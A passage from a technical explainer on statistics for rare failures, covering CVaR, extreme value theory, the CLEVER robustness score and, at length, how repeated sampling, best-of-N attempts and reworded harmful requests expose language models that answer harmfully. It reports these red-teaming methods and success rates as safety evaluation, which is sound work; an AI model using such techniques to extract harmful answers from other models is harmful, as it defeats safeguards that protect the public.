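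Random tests normally cannot provide this guarantee, but smoothing can because it averages over noise whose distribution is known exactly. This limits how fast the average can change as the image changes. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so the network inside it may still mislabel an image after a tiny change.

Since q is unknown, it has to be estimated from samples, and here a "failure" is a noisy copy that gets a different label. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the zero-failure bound at 99.9% confidence is

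q ≥ 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993,

which makes z about 3.8. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even for a network that gives every possible image the same label and so has no limit on its true radius. With a million clean samples the limit rises only to about 4.3σ. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million samples, and 6σ would take about 7 billion, for each image. Using stronger noise extends the radius more cheaply, but it also hides more of the image and usually makes the classifier less accurate.

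## Percentiles, tail averages and fitted tails

The mean gives rare failures little weight, and the sample maximum depends on a single trial. Percentiles and tail averages lie between the two, because they describe a stated share of the worst outcomes. A fitted tail estimates outcomes worse than any in the test.

### Percentiles and CVaR

The 99th percentile error is the smallest level that at least 99% of outcomes do not exceed. Researchers also rate analog chips by a low percentile of accuracy over random devices. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a term from finance, is the average outcome in the worst fraction e of trials.

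Controller A's 99th percentile error is 1 m, because 99.9% of its landings miss by exactly 1 m. Its worst 1% of landings consists of the 0.1% that miss by 500 m and another 0.9% that miss by 1 m, so the average over the worst 1% is

(0.001 × 500 m + 0.009 × 1 m) / 0.01 = 50.9 m.

The three imaginary controllers have similar means but very different tails:

| Controller | Mean | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Average of the worst 1% |
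|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (500 m miss once in 1,000) | 1.499 m | 1 m | 1 m | 50.9 m |
| B (always 1.6 m) | 1.6 m | 1.6 m | 1.6 m | 1.6 m |
| C (power law, tail index 1.5) | 1.5 m | 10.8 m | 50 m | 32.3 m |

Like the median, the 99th percentile does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are. CVaR does, and would rise to about 50 km if A's bad landings missed by 500 km. Of the three controllers, C has the worst 99th percentile, but A has the worst CVaR.

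CVaR depends heavily on e. At e = 100% it equals the mean, and as e shrinks it approaches the true worst case. For A it is 6 m at 10% and 500 m at 0.1%. Testers should therefore fix e before the test, as they should a failure threshold. They should also report the percentile next to CVaR, since the average alone can mislead. At e = 1%, A's CVaR is 50.9 m, but none of its landings misses by close to that distance.

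### How few trials inform these summaries

To estimate the 99th percentile from 1,000 trials, testers rank the scores and take roughly the tenth-largest. The number of scores above the true percentile follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10, which gives a confidence interval without any assumption about the tail. The 95% interval runs from the 18th-largest score to the fourth-largest. For controller C, whose true 99th percentile is 10.8 m, that would typically be about 7 m to 20 m.

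Estimating higher percentiles soon requires many more trials. A 95% upper confidence limit on the 99.9th percentile requires at least 2,995 trials, the same number required for the sample maximum to reach 99.9% coverage.

The simplest estimate of CVaR is the average of the worst eN scores, or ten scores for the worst 1% of 1,000 trials. In such a test, A's estimated CVaR is 1 m if no failure occurs (a 37% chance), 50.9 m if one occurs (37%) and 100.8 m if two occur (18%). A single failure in the sample raises the estimate sharply, but the estimate, like every other summary, cannot reflect a failure that never occurred. If the tail index is 2 or less, the estimate also has infinite variance, so its error bars are as unreliable as those of the mean.

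Testers can put an upper limit on CVaR only if they know an upper limit on the score. Suppose that 1,000 landings all miss by 1 m and that no landing can miss by more than 1 km. At 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of landings miss by more than 1 m, so the average of the worst 1% is at most about 300 m. Without the 1 km limit, that average could be arbitrarily large.

### CVaR in a test of digit classification

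*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) compared CVaR with an ordinary success rate for a network that classified 8×8-pixel images of handwritten digits with 98% test accuracy. Kishida generated random inputs from six distributions, all with the same mean and covariance as the images of the digit 6. The score for each input was its margin, the network's output for "6" minus its largest output for any other digit. A positive margin means a correct answer and lower margins are worse, so CVaR here is the average of the lowest 20% of margins.

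| Input distribution | Mean margin | Share correct | Average of the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.105 | 100% | 6.450 |
| Normal | 7.116 | 100% | 4.280 |
| Power law | 7.637 | 97.3% | 3.941 |
| Lognormal | 7.424 | 98.6% | 3.869 |
| Weibull | 7.324 | 98.5% | 3.834 |
| Student's t | 5.841 | 94.3% | −0.092 |

The success rate is the same for uniform and normal inputs, but CVaR shows that the network's worst margins were much smaller on the normal ones. The next three distributions have higher mean margins than the normal but worse CVaR. For Student's t, a heavy-tailed distribution, the worst fifth of margins averages slightly below zero although only 5.7% of the answers were wrong, so some of the errors must have been large.

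CVaR does not replace the success rate. Power-law inputs caused nearly twice as many errors as Weibull inputs, yet their CVaR was slightly better. The worst 20% of trials is also too large a share to reveal rare failures. If one trial in a thousand had a margin of −10 instead of 6, their average would fall by only 0.08.

The figures in the table are ordinary sample averages. Kishida's main contribution is a method for worst-case CVaR, which is the largest CVaR that any distribution with a given mean and covariance could have. For a single score with mean μ and standard deviation v, the known formula is

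μ + v √((1 − e)/e).

With controller A's true mean and standard deviation, this gives about 158 m for the worst 1%, above the actual 50.9 m. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it needs the right mean and covariance. If testers estimated them from 1,000 landings without a failure, the standard deviation would be zero and the worst-case CVaR would be 1 m. Kishida recommends accounting for uncertainty in these inputs when choosing e, and checking the result against the CVaR of separate data.

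### The cost of assuming a shape

Assuming a shape for the distribution can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Kielhöfer (2024), in *Robustness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, estimated the 5th percentile of a robustness score with and without such an assumption. The score was the largest change to an image's pixels that a digit classifier provably withstands, and computing it takes hours per image. The assumption-free interval used about 1,000 images for each of three networks and between 4,000 and 10,800 hours of computing. A second method, which assumed that the scores follow a log-normal distribution, used about 30 images and took between 30 and 62 hours on average.

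Kielhöfer repeated the second method 100 times per network with different images. For the three networks, its interval did not overlap the assumption-free interval in 5, 14 and 19 of the 100 runs. The results varied so much that comparing one run from each could have ranked two of the networks in the wrong order. The program also discarded some evidence against the log-normal assumption. If a new image reduced the calculated probability to zero for every candidate value, the program removed that image and stopped. Kielhöfer concluded that the assumption is too strict to be reliable.

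### Fitting only the tail

A log-normal fit uses every score, so its estimate of the extreme scores depends mostly on the many ordinary ones. With extreme value theory, researchers instead fit a curve to the extreme scores alone. They have used it to forecast a language model's worst behaviour over far more queries than they tested.

The method starts with a high threshold u and the excesses, the amounts by which scores exceed it. For a wide class of distributions, the excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution if u is high enough. The chance that an excess is larger than y is then

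(1 + ξy/b)^(−1/ξ),

where b sets the scale and ξ is the shape parameter. A positive ξ means a power-law tail with index 1/ξ. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/b), an exponential tail. A negative ξ means that scores cannot exceed u + b/|ξ|.

Suppose a controller makes 10,000 landings and 200 of them miss by more than 10 m, the worst by 54 m. Testers set u at 10 m and fit the curve to the 200 excesses by maximum likelihood, which selects the values of ξ and b that make the data most probable. Suppose the result is ξ = 0.25 and b = 4 m. To estimate the chance of a miss above 100 m, they multiply the share of landings above 10 m by the chance of an excess above 90 m:

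0.02 × (1 + 0.25 × 90/4)^(−4) ≈ 0.00001,

or about one landing in 96,000. The same curve gives 28 m for the 99.9th percentile and 39 m for the average of the worst 0.1%.

The estimate is very uncertain because a small change in ξ has a large effect far from the data. The standard error of ξ is approximately (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of excesses, or 0.09 here. A likelihood-based 95% interval runs from roughly one in 14,000 to one in 3 million. The zero-failure bound, which requires no assumption about the tail, is about one in 3,300 landings for misses above 100 m, so the fit lowers the upper limit only by a factor of about four. Assuming an exponential tail would have given an estimate of one in a billion.

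The last step is to check whether the result is stable at other thresholds. If the curve is right above 10 m, it is also right above any higher threshold, with the same ξ and a larger b:

| Threshold | Landings above it | Expected b | Standard error of ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 200 | 4.0 m | 0.09 |
| 15 m | 67 | 5.25 m | 0.15 |
| 20 m | 29 | 6.5 m | 0.23 |

A steady drift in ξ as the threshold rises suggests that the lowest threshold includes too many ordinary landings. But the check quickly loses power as fewer landings exceed the threshold. With only 29 excesses, the estimate of ξ could be 0.6 by chance, which would imply a much heavier tail.

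### When extrapolation fails

A rare second mode is the most serious problem. Suppose the same controller also misses by 500 m once in 50,000 landings because of a separate fault. There is an 82% chance that 10,000 landings contain no such miss. In that case, the fitted curve would put the chance of a miss of 500 m or more at one in 50 million, a thousand times too low. The stability check would not detect this error, since every excess in the data comes from the ordinary landings. Extrapolation works only if the unseen failures have the same cause as the bad trials in the sample, and testers need engineering knowledge to judge that.

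Dependence between trials makes the interval too narrow, as it does for a failure rate. A common remedy is to keep only the largest score from each group of related trials, such as the answers to one prompt, but this can leave very few excesses.

Limits on the score cause a different error. When a simulator stops flights that stray too far, the worst flights all get nearly the same score. A curve fitted to those scores reflects the stopping rule and gives little information about how far the aircraft would have strayed. A curve fitted to accuracy scores can also assign probability to impossible values, below 0 or above 1.

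### The CLEVER score

In the best-known use of extreme value theory on neural networks, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tried to estimate the worst case from random samples. Their paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, deals with the smallest change an attacker can make to an image that causes a classifier to mislabel it. Attack programs give only an upper limit on the size of that change, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller one.

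The CLEVER score relies on the slope of the network's output. Let g be the margin between the predicted label and a rival label, and let L, the local Lipschitz constant, be the steepest slope of that margin within a distance R of the image. A change smaller than both g/L and R cannot reduce the margin to zero, so it cannot produce the rival label. If g is 6, L is 3 and R is at least 2, the attacker has to move the image by at least 2.

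This guarantee is sound if L is known, but finding the steepest slope is very hard when the image has thousands of pixel values. Weng and colleagues therefore measured the slope at random points near the image, in 500 batches of 1,024 points. They kept the steepest slope in each batch and fitted an extreme value distribution to these 500 maxima. This older form of the theory uses the maxima of batches instead of excesses over a threshold, and it allows three families of distributions, for positive, zero and negative ξ. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull, the family with negative ξ, because it has a finite upper end, which they used as their estimate of L.

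A standard goodness-of-fit test accepted the reverse Weibull curve for nearly all images. This is weaker support than it seems, because the curve was fitted to the same maxima it was tested on, which makes the test lenient. The quantity needed, the curve's upper end, also lies beyond most or all of the data.

Real attacks were a harder test of the CLEVER score, which is wrong as a lower limit if an attack succeeds with a smaller change. For two large image classifiers, this happened for at most 4% of images under the strongest attack, measured by total distance. For a third, Inception-v3, it happened for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target label, although Weng and colleagues report that the gaps were fairly small. These percentages are minimums, since a stronger attack could expose more errors.

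### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function, which rounds each input value to one of 255 levels per unit, in front of an ordinary network. The rounding hardly changes the image, so the network is about as easy to fool as before. But the output is now flat between steps. Random points almost never land on a step, so CLEVER measures a slope of zero and gives the network the highest possible score.

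CLEVER is meant only for functions without sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very narrow ramp. Suppose a network has a single input and the ramps cover one ten-millionth of its range. The ramps are then ten million times as steep as the line the staircase follows, but there is a 95% chance that none of CLEVER's 512,000 sample points would land on them. These slopes are a rare second mode, and the fitted curve doesn't reflect them, just as it wouldn't reflect an unseen 500 m landing. Goodfellow added that rounding in computer arithmetic can hide slopes in the same way, with no warning to the user.

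Weng and most of the same team replied six months later in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). They argued that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can apply the staircase as usual but compute slopes as if it left the input unchanged. They tried this on a 121-layer image classifier with two transformations that hide slopes. Coarser colours lowered the average score for the easiest target label from 0.142 to 0.102, and JPEG compression lowered it to 0.115. Neither transformation made the network look more robust, and they concluded that they had remedied Goodfellow's concerns.

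The reply works for a known staircase, but it does not help a tester who does not know that something in the network hides its slopes. It also leaves Goodfellow's basic objection unanswered, because a corrected estimate of L is still an estimate.

### What later work found

Later researchers kept using CLEVER but mostly accepted Goodfellow's distinction. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) records his point as a "soundness problem". *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a software library for testing classifiers and includes CLEVER as an estimate. The fitting method also spread beyond image classifiers. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) uses a reverse Weibull fit to estimate how sharply a control system's behaviour can change.

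Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, studied networks built from ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. They showed that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no algorithm with a practical running time can guarantee even a rough approximation of L for every such network. Their own method computes L exactly, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

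CLEVER can be checked directly against exact values, at least on small networks. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) did this with a method that also controls rounding errors. On a digit classifier with 784 inputs, CLEVER's estimate of L was almost exact. On a tiny network with two inputs, at a point chosen to be difficult, it was 12.7% too low, which would make the estimated safe distance about 15% too large. Three methods with mathematical guarantees gave estimates that were 87% too low there, because ordinary computer arithmetic had invalidated their guarantees.

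*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review from July 2026, describes extreme-value methods such as CLEVER as scalable and often close to the true value, but without formal certificates. Methods with stronger guarantees take considerably more computing time.

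## When the chance of failure differs from input to input

A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so each query has its own failure probability, p. Testers who try many different queries once each can estimate only the average of p over all queries, called the pooled rate, P. Two models with the same pooled rate can differ greatly in how p varies from query to query.

### Two models with the same pooled rate

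In a hypothetical example, every query to model 1 has a 0.001 probability of failing. For model 2, one query in a hundred has a 0.1 probability of failing and the rest never fail. Both models have an average failure rate of 0.001 across all queries.

If testers draw a new random query for every trial, each trial fails with probability 0.001 with either model. The results follow the same distribution, so testers can't tell the models apart however many trials they run. They can tell them apart by repeating each query many times. After 1,000 answers to each query, about 63% of model 1's queries have failed at least once, compared with 1% of model 2's.

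Far fewer repeats are enough to notice the difference. With 10 answers to each of 1,000 queries, both models produce about 10 failures on average. Model 2 will typically fail more than once on two or three queries, but fewer than one in 20 tests of model 1 will contain such a query. The correlation r between answers to the same query, which determines the effective number of trials, equals the variance of p across queries divided by P(1 − P). It is zero for model 1 and about 0.1 for model 2.

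The pooled rate is all an operator needs if every use is a new random query, since a million such uses produce about 1,000 failures with either model. The models differ when users repeat a query. With model 1, a user who repeats any query about 700 times has a 50% chance of getting a harmful answer. With model 2, about seven attempts give the same chance for 1% of queries, and the rest never produce a harmful answer. Developers could therefore eliminate model 2's failures by blocking that 1%, but blocking 1% of queries would barely reduce model 1's failures.

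### How the share of queries without a failure shrinks

For a single query, the chance of no failure in n answers is again (1 − p)^n. The share of queries with no failure after n answers is therefore

S(n) = the average of (1 − p)^n over all queries.

S(1) is 1 − P, however much p varies. S(2) also depends on the average of p², so two answers per query begin to reveal the variation. For a given pooled rate, S(n) is lowest when every query has the same p. Applying the pooled rate to every query therefore overestimates how many queries eventually fail, unless p is the same for all of them.

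When n is large, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np) for small p. Queries with p well above 1/n have almost all failed by then, and those with p well below 1/n have mostly not. S(n) is thus roughly the share of queries with p below 1/n. Suppose the density of p near zero is C·p^(b − 1) for some positive b. The share below 1/n is then (C/b)·n^(−b). Averaging e^(−np) over the density changes only the constant:

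S(n) ≈ C·Γ(b)·n^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

When b is smaller, more queries have a p close to zero, so the curve falls more slowly. Ten times as many answers reduce the share of queries without a failure to a tenth if b is 1, but only to half if b is 0.3. Not every model follows such a power law. If some queries never fail, the curve levels off, as model 2's does at 99%. If no query has a p below some minimum, the curve eventually falls exponentially, as model 1's does.

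### Power laws in repeated sampling

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this relationship to explain a puzzling result from other researchers, who had let language models attempt mathematics problems many times or had repeatedly tried to make them answer harmful prompts. The negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts, even though the chance of no success on any single problem falls exponentially. When nearly every prompt has succeeded at least once, this negative logarithm almost equals the share of prompts that have not, so it follows the same law as n^(−b).

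Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the exponential fall on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. They then proved that a density like p^(b − 1) near zero produces the power law and, under mild conditions, is the only kind that does. Llama 3 8B was an exception that fits this explanation. It gave a harmful answer to every prompt within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no group of prompts with p close to zero, and its curve fell faster than a power law.

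The exponent depends on the choice of prompts as well as on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may appear partly because benchmark designers aim for a range of difficulty, and partly because researchers are more interested in results that show a power law. With only 159 prompts, the end of the curve also depends on just a few of them.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned the curve into a forecast. They assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family with two parameters, α and β, whose density near zero behaves like p^(α − 1). The exact curve is then

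S(n) = Γ(α + β)·Γ(β + n) / (Γ(β)·Γ(α + β + n)),

which falls like n^(−α). In one of their simulations α is 0.4 and β is 4, so the pooled rate is 9.1%. With these values, 26% of queries still have no failure after 100 answers, and 4% have none after 10,000. If every query failed with probability 9.1%, fewer than one in 10,000 would get through 100 answers.

Using 100 attempts per query, Feng and colleagues predicted the share of queries that would produce a harmful answer within 1,000 attempts. Their average error was below two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. They warn that the fitted values apply only to the query set used. Forecasts for many more attempts depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. 100 answers are barely enough to distinguish a query that fails once in 10,000 attempts from one that never fails, yet the beta curve implies that every query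 fails eventually.

### Five models and 313 harmful requests

Angell and colleagues also ran the test described earlier for Olmo-3-7B on four other small open models. They used the same 313 harmful requests, with no added text to get around the models' safety training. StrongREJECT, a language model used as a judge, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

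| Model | Requests answered harmfully when the model always picks the most probable word | Requests with a harmful answer among 10,000 random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Even the requests with no harmful answer may not be safe, since the 95% upper bound on p after 10,000 clean answers is 0.03%.

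The ranking of the models depended on the number of answers per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more requests after 1,000 answers each. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, also found that safety rankings can change when testers sample repeatedly. Rankings of attacks can change too. Feng and colleagues tried two methods on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that succeeded less often on a single attempt had the higher success rate after 15 attempts.

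Such reversals occur when one model's failures fall on fewer queries. Suppose 2% of model 2's queries failed with probability 0.1, instead of 1%. Its pooled rate would be twice model 1's, but after 17 answers per query, more of model 1's queries than model 2's would have failed at least once. Anyone reporting a safety ranking therefore needs to say how many answers each query received. A developer who expects one-off questions and one who expects persistent attackers could reasonably choose different models.

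### How a judge's mistakes accumulate

Suppose the judge wrongly flags each harmless answer with probability f, independently of its other mistakes, and catches every harmful one. The share of requests with no flagged answer is then

(1 − f)^n · S(n).

If f is one in 10,000 and n is 10,000, the first factor is 0.37. The judge would then flag 63% of requests, almost exactly the figure for Qwen2.5-7B, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

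The results limit how much the judge's mistakes can explain. The judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so if f were the same for every request and model, it could be at most about one in 51,000. At that rate, mistakes could account for all of Olmo's flagged requests, but Llama-3.1-8B must still have answered at least 68% of requests harmfully.

However, f probably does vary. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people check 6,642 outputs from four open models that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged. The paper's counts and percentages contradict each other, so the share of harmless outputs was either 22% or 78%. The higher figure seems more likely, because the paper also reports that the lowest harm ratings were the most common. The raters were not especially lenient, since they counted unworkable instructions as harmful if the model was trying to comply. The accuracy of four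 other judges also varied with the attack, the model and the type of request. Many of the outputs came from prompts altered to defeat safety training. Such alterations can distort the answers, so StrongREJECT may be more accurate on the plain requests that Angell and colleagues used.

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, but they report no human check of the flagged answers. They compared a faster estimation method with the 10,000 plain samples, but the same judge scored both, so the comparison could not reveal the judge's errors. A constant rate of judge error cannot explain the Llama results, so repeated sampling probably does expose many requests that a single answer misses. The lower percentages, for Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B, are much less certain.

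A human check would be feasible because it would cover only 56 requests (17.9% of 313), and one confirmed harmful answer is enough for each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged answers per request. If f is one in 10,000, the chance of five or more false flags in 10,000 answers is only 0.4%. But requiring five flags would also miss nearly all requests that actually produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts.

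### The effect of rewording a request

The failure probability of a request can also depend heavily on its wording. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests; it refused the other four. They then estimated p for every version by importance sampling, which draws answers from a deliberately unsafe variant of the model and corrects for the difference.

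Rewording a request often changed p by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the most harmful paraphrase, and the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.02% to 45%.

Plain sampling supported these estimates. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimated p. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

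This compares one wording with the worst of 25, so it does not show that a typical paraphrase is riskier than the original. Angell and colleagues call the paraphrases generally equivalent in meaning, but one of their published examples leaves out a whole sentence of the request. Even so, the results suggest that testing a single wording 10,000 times provides little assurance about other wordings of the same request. Testers who care about the request itself need to sample wordings as well as answers.

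### Forecasting the worst query in deployment

After release, a model will receive far more queries than its developers can test, and some may have a higher chance of failure, p, than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the highest p among those queries. They estimate p for each test query, convert it to the score −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores. They fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and extend the line to rarer queries. Extreme value theory suggests this relationship should be roughly linear for many distributions.

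On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in a hundred has a p above 10⁻⁶ and one in a thousand has a p above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Extending the line gives 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would therefore be expected to fail about once in 60 answers, compared with about once in 10,000 for the riskiest query in the test.

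Jones and colleagues used a language model to generate 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Measuring very small values of p by sampling would have taken a lot of computation, so in most experiments they instead calculated the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. This is much faster, but it leaves out every other harmful answer.

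Forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 queries were compared with the highest failure probability, p, among 10,000 to 90,000 separate queries. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a log-normal curve fitted to all the scores. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method underestimated the risk, the more dangerous error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

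In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues tested the method on sampled answers. They drew 100 or 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a keyword from the harmful information. Their forecasts of the highest p were off by 0.17 on average and were right in 75% of cases about whether it would exceed one half. The keyword is an imperfect sign of harm because a harmless answer can contain it too.

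Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast using estimates of p based on the judge's scores, which count any harmful answer, not just one chosen sentence. If a share F of test queries has a p no higher than some level, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that level is 1 − F^n. For example, if 1% of test queries have a p above 0.1, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will too. This version does not extend a curve beyond the data, so it gives no chance of a new query having a higher p than every query tested.

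The researchers randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to the test and used the rest as new queries. They found the predictions reliable, but show the agreement only in a graph, without an error figure. If they assigned each paraphrase separately, as their description suggests, almost every request had versions in both groups. In that case, the experiment shows that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests, but not whether it works for new requests.

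Both forecasts assume that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in real use. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when this is false, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new applications for it. The choice of distribution can matter a lot. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers to artificially generated prompts. The probabilities varied substantially with how the prompts were generated, and Eshra and colleagues caution that these probabilities do not estimate how common such answers are in real use.

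Kinds of query missing from the test affect the highest p far more than they affect the pooled rate. Suppose one real query in 10,000 is of a kind that the test left out and that always fails. These queries raise the pooled rate by only 0.0001, but 90,000 real queries will almost certainly include at least one of them, so the highest p will be 1 whatever the forecast was.

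## Estimating failure probabilities too small for plain sampling

Some of the failure probabilities in the last section were around one in a million. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 100 million trials to estimate one of them with a relative standard error of 10%. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting can need far fewer, because they make failures more common during the test and then correct the estimate to account for this.

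### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers draw the conditions of each trial from a second distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are more common. They weight each failure by the probability density of its conditions under the test distribution divided by their density under the proposal, and they count each success as zero. The average over all trials is the estimate of p.

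Let f(x) be the density of conditions x under the test distribution and g(x) their density under the proposal, and let F(x) be 1 if the system fails under x and 0 if it does not. The expected value of the estimate is then

Σ g(x) · F(x) · f(x)/g(x)

= Σ F(x) · f(x) = p,

with integrals in place of the sums if the conditions vary continuously. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any proposal that gives some probability to every possible failure.

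Suppose severe gusts occur in one landing in 10,000, and a controller fails in 10% of severe gusts and never otherwise, so the failure probability p is 0.00001. Testers choose a proposal in which half of the landings have severe gusts. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 trials they would see about 50 failures, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00001. The standard error is 14% of p. Plain sampling would need about 5.3 million trials for the same standard error.

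The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the test distribution does. Every failure would then have a weight of exactly p, and a single trial would give the right answer. Testers can't build this proposal because they would need to know p first. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the error of a realistic proposal into two parts. After some rearrangement, their formula for the squared standard error, as a fraction of p², is

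(1 − r + D)/(rN),

where r is the share of proposal trials that fail and D is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their mean. In the gust example r is 0.05 and D is zero. A more aggressive proposal increases r, but it usually makes the weights less even, which increases D.

### Failures that the proposal rarely produces

Now suppose the controller also fails every time in dense fog, which occurs in one landing in 50,000. The true p is 0.00003. The testers don't know about the fog and use the same proposal, which produces everything except severe gusts half as often as the test distribution does.

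About 99% of their 1,000-trial tests contain no fog. These tests put p near 0.00001, a third of the true value, and their apparent standard error of 14% does not reveal the underestimate. In the other 1%, one foggy landing with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 0.002, 67 times too high. The average over all possible tests is still correct.

Such weights are loosely called heavy-tailed. Here D is about 2,200 and the true standard error is 6.7 times p. Plain sampling with 1,000 trials would have had a standard error of 5.8 times p, so the proposal made the estimate slightly less precise.

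Because half of the trials came from ordinary conditions, no weight could exceed 2, so the testers need at most twice as many trials as they would with plain sampling. If they had drawn only severe gusts, their estimate would have missed the failures in fog no matter how many trials they ran.

### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration of importance sampling on neural controllers in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. At DeepMind, they trained agents to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of about another 300,000 episodes would still have had a 7% chance of containing no falls.

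The final agent fell too rarely for its falls to show which starting positions were dangerous. Earlier versions had fallen much more often during training, so Uesato and colleagues used the training records to train a second network to predict the chance of a fall, given the starting position and the stage of training. To find a failure, they drew a batch of starting positions from the test distribution, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall, and repeated this until it fell.

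In the humanoid task, the search took an average of 33 episodes to find a fall for the median of the five agents tested, compared with 110,000 for plain sampling. The search took about 76 minutes, including 70 minutes to train the predictor, and plain sampling took 77 hours. Replaying the starting positions that had caused falls in training took a median of 10,000 episodes, and for one agent it found no falls. In a driving simulator, where a failure was a collision with a wall, the median was 5 episodes for the search and 1,000 for plain sampling.

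To estimate the failure probability p, rather than only find a failure, Uesato and colleagues drew starting positions from the test distribution and accepted each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of a fall. They weighted the resulting falls to correct for this selection. The square root minimises the error when the predictions are right, because the same starting position can lead to a fall in one run and not in another.

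For the humanoid, 15,000 episodes were enough for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of three of the true failure probability, compared with 510,000 for plain sampling. For driving, the numbers were 750 and 11,000. The true probabilities came from 20 million plain episodes for the humanoid and 5 million for driving. The 34-fold reduction for the humanoid was much smaller than the roughly 3,000-fold reduction the same predictor had achieved in finding a single fall, because an estimate has to include every common way of falling.

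The estimates also helped choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. Plain sampling found no falls for 36 of them, even after 500,000 episodes, so it could not rank those 36. Importance sampling led to a choice more than three times as reliable.

The method assumes that the final agent fails in similar ways to its weaker predecessors. If the predictor rates a dangerous starting position as safe, a typical estimate will be too low, as in the fog example. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this but note that a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate the danger, which is the safer error. They also suggest running plain sampling alongside the method and using the plain-sampling estimate if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the computation. The method needs detailed training records, so it is mainly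 useful to developers.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps, so a failure probability of one in a million can become six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten once the previous one is reached. The idea dates from 1951, and Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks, using the same score s that defines failure.

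The method starts with 10,000 inputs from the test distribution and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. The lowest score among the survivors becomes the first level. The method then copies survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again and perturbs each copy with a long series of small random moves, rejecting any move that would take its score below the level. The result approximates 10,000 fresh draws from the part of the test distribution above that level. These steps repeat until the level reaches zero, where failures begin. Multiplying the shares that survived each step gives the estimated failure probability.

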